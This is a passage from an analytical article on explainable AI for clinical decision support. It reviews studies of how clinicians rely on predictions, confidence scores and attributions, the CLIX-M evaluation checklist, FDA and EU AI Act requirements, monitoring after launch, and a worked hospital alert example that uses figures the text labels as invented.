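The best evidence is for showing the prediction alone, because clinicians' decisions usually improved as soon as they saw a correct one. Showing it as a probability may be better than showing a verdict. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this on a task outside medicine. People got 24.6% of answers right on their own and 53.5% to 60.5% with AI support, with no significant difference among the four kinds tested. People who saw the AI's probability recovered from its errors in 37.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for those who saw explanations written by a language model. But they also agreed less often with correct predictions (75.8% against 84.2%), so they may have been more sceptical of the AI in general.

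A label can present an attribution as a statement about the model, for example: "Inputs that moved this forecast most, compared with the average patient on this ward. Changing them may not help the patient." This label is accurate and easy to add, but a busy doctor may not read it, and none of the experiments described earlier compared labelled attributions with unlabelled ones.

The case for counterfactuals is weaker on a ward. In the study by Brown and colleagues, counterfactuals changed clinicians' rankings of features less than attributions did, and the German cardiologist's warning about transfusions shows how easily a counterfactual could be mistaken for a treatment plan. They may suit conversations with patients better. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that patients in a study were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning,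 though satisfaction isn't evidence of better decisions.

A less familiar option is to show how well the model did on similar past cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) with 272 members of the public, who judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right in 80% of the cases. Participants made 40 judgements and learned after each one whether they had been right.

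| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also did slightly better than the model itself, unlike the anaesthetists who used Prescience. But the similar-case group beat the prediction-alone group by only 2.5 points, and the paper's standard errors suggest that this gap could be due to chance.

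The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. In four of them, the confidence score and the similar-case accuracy were both appropriately low, and people who saw either one were less likely to follow the model than people who saw the prediction alone. In the other four, both figures were misleadingly high. Compared with people who saw the prediction alone, the odds of following the model's error were 2.8 times as high for those who saw the confidence score and 1.9 times as high for those who saw the similar-case accuracy.

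*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) appears to discuss the same experiment and draws recommendations for doctors from it. It describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the 2025 results don't support that. The figure made people more likely to follow such errors than the prediction alone did, and its advantage over the confidence score was not significant. The researchers had also chosen cases in which the similar-case figure and the confidence score were both high or both low, so the figure could not expose an error that the score missed.

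On a ward, the display might read: "Of the last 40 alerts for patients like this one, 14 came before a deterioration." That is 35%, but with so few alerts the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 50%. The hospital also has to define "like this one". If the model's probabilities are accurate for such patients, this track record will mostly repeat the predicted risk. The hospital would do better to correct inaccurate probabilities than to display the discrepancy.

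### What the CLIX-M checklist tests

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 items for evaluating explainable AI (XAI) in clinical tools. Two of its authors, Rahman and Delaforce, also worked on the Queensland alert study. The right-hand column below sorts the items by what they can establish.

| Item | What developers or evaluators report | What it tests |
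|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the explanation is for | Nothing by itself |
| 2. Domain relevance | Ratings of relevance to the clinical task | Usability |
| 3. Coherence | Ratings of fit with clinical reasoning | Usability |
| 4. Actionability | Ratings of how far it supports action | Usability |
| 5. Correctness | Share of explanations that match a known answer | Validity, if the answer is about the model |
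| 6. Confidence | Variation after resampling or retraining | Validity |
| 7. Consistency | Agreement between settings, models and methods | Validity |
| 8. Robustness | How they combined several methods, if they did | Validity, indirectly |
| 9. Causal validity | Whether the explanation captures causes | Validity for the patient |
| 10. Narrative reasoning | Links to the course of the illness | Usability |
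| 11. Bias and fairness | Unfairness that the explanations revealed | The model |
| 12. Troubleshooting | Main features in right and wrong predictions | The model |
| 13. Interpretation | What the findings mean overall | Nothing by itself |
| 14. Limitations | What the explanation can't do | Nothing by itself |

Item 5 is the most important for validity and the easiest to misuse. For images, Brankovic and colleagues suggest measuring overlap with known relevant regions, but this tests localisation, not validity. A planted feature is a better reference. Items 11 and 12 use explanations to find faults in the model, so their results mean little if the explanations have failed items 5 to 7.

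Brankovic and colleagues also advise showing clinicians only features that are highly relevant and actionable. They would leave out length of stay, for example, because nobody can act on it. Such filtering could make a correct attribution misleading. Suppose a forecast is 21 points above average, with +12 from length of stay, +6 from age, +2 from breathing and +1 from pulse. With length of stay and age removed, breathing is at the top of the list, although it explains less than a tenth of the difference. A line reading "other factors: +18" would prevent the misunderstanding.

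None of the checklist's 14 items requires comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation, so a display could do well on all of them and still make decisions worse. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan a wider expert consensus. They recommend stating explicitly that non-causal explanations can't guide the choice of treatment, which supports labelling.

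### What current rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration issued its latest guidance on clinical decision support on 29 January 2026. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding and explains which software escapes regulation as a medical device. To escape, software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
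2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations and doesn't direct their decisions.
4. It lets them review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

An attribution could help software meet the fourth condition. One of the guidance's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails this condition partly because the clinician can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation. It also fails because the developer says too little about the inputs and the data behind the algorithm. The FDA recommends plain-language descriptions of both, along with validation results and warnings about missing or unexpected values, and an attribution provides none of these. The guidance also describes no test of whether the listed variables are the right ones, so a perturbation artefact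 could appear to show what influenced the recommendation.

No attribution would be enough for a ward alert to meet the fourth condition. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis. One of its examples of a device is software that checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration and alerts staff. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, unless the tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 version removed most of the language that made urgent software fail the third condition automatically, and gave urgency more weight under the fourth.

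Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "sufficient transparency to enable users to interpret the system's output". Abgrall and colleagues note that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and requires documentation and information, not explanation software. An attribution is therefore optional. It could be part of the required information if it is valid and the instructions say what it means, but it can't replace the rest of that information.

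These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* links the earlier date to the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. A ward alert sold as a medical device would normally fall under the 2028 date.

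Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers systems listed in Annex III, including those for emergency triage, so it would not normally apply to an alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where it does apply, a list of model inputs is only part of the explanation, because the patient is also entitled to know how the hospital used the forecast.

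### Checks after launch

An attribution that passed its tests before launch can become wrong or misleading even if the explanation software doesn't change. Suppose the background data come from the summer, when the average forecast was 5%, and winter infections raise the average to 9%. A patient with a forecast of 9% is now typical of the ward, but the screen still shows three reasons for the four percentage points above the summer average.

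The hospital should repeat the validity tests whenever the supplier retrains the model or changes the explanation settings, or the patients, measuring equipment or treatment rules change noticeably. Between these changes, it can rerun the attributions for a sample of recent alerts every few months. It also needs to store each list of attributions it displays, along with the versions of the model and background data, because otherwise nobody can reconstruct what a clinician saw.

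Abgrall and colleagues want clinicians to help evaluate models throughout their use, much as they report side effects of drugs. Clinicians' reports are valuable, especially about faulty inputs, but they are a poor main safeguard. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Practising physicians gave the treatment to a series of these patients and received feedback. They could have learned from the feedback that all the patients were equally sensitive (in one experiment, the medicine was moderately effective for both groups), but they struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

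Ward staff often get worse feedback than that, because a patient they rescued can look the same in the records as a false alarm. The experiments concerned labels for patients, not attributions, but a hospital that waits for clinicians to notice a faulty list relies on the same kind of learning.

A better safeguard is to have reviewers who haven't seen the forecasts check a regular sample of patients, including some without alerts. Small samples will miss gradual changes. The hospital needs about 290 alerts from before a change and 290 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 70% to 80% of alerts.

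### One ward alert, from tests to decision

Suppose a hospital is considering an alert that shows the risk of deterioration and three features. In the hospital's own records, 300 of every 1,000 alerts came before a deterioration, which the hospital considers good enough to use. It still has to decide whether to show the three features. All the results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Decision | What would remove the list |
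|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new random seeds | The top three change for 25% of patients with 100 background records and 3% with 1,000 | Keep, using 1,000 records | Frequent changes even with more records |
| Planted feature | It appears in 85% of forecasts that depend on it and 15% of those that don't | Keep | Similar rates in both groups |
| Values from matched patients | Nine in ten highlighted features move the forecast by at least five points | Keep | Most highlighted features hardly move it |
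| Causal diagram | Delivered oxygen often raises the forecast | Relabel | Staff still read the list as treatment advice |
| Trial with clinicians | Staff answer more true alerts and more false ones | Remove | This result |

The highlight on oxygen describes the model accurately, but turning the oxygen down could harm the patient. The hospital therefore adds the label suggested earlier and asks a group of nurses and doctors what they would do about the highlighted oxygen. If anyone would reduce it because of the list, the hospital should move treatments into the "other factors" line and ask again.

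The trial compares the forecast alone with the forecast plus the labelled list. The list appears only when an alert goes off, so it can't help with patients the model misses. The trial therefore has to test whether the list makes staff better at telling true alerts from false ones. Suppose the response rates match those in the invented four-arm trial. With the forecast alone, staff call the emergency team for 84% of true alerts and 48% of false ones. Adding the list raises those rates to 88% and 60%.

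| Display | True alerts answered (of 300) | False alerts answered (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 252 | 336 |
| Forecast with list | 264 | 420 |
| Forecast alone, plus 96 more alerts chosen at random | 263 | 421 |

The list leads to 96 more calls, 12 of them for patients who are deteriorating. Choosing 96 of the unanswered alerts at random would have found 11 deteriorating patients. The list has made staff more willing to respond but hardly any better at judging which alerts are true. The hospital should remove the list and show the forecast alone. If it wants more responses, it can tell staff to answer more alerts.

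Showing the forecast alone is also better if the trial is too small to detect a difference between the two displays, because staff need time to read the list and the hospital must retest it after every update. But if the list had raised the number of true alerts answered to 264 and cut the number of false ones to 280, it would have been better to show the list with its label.
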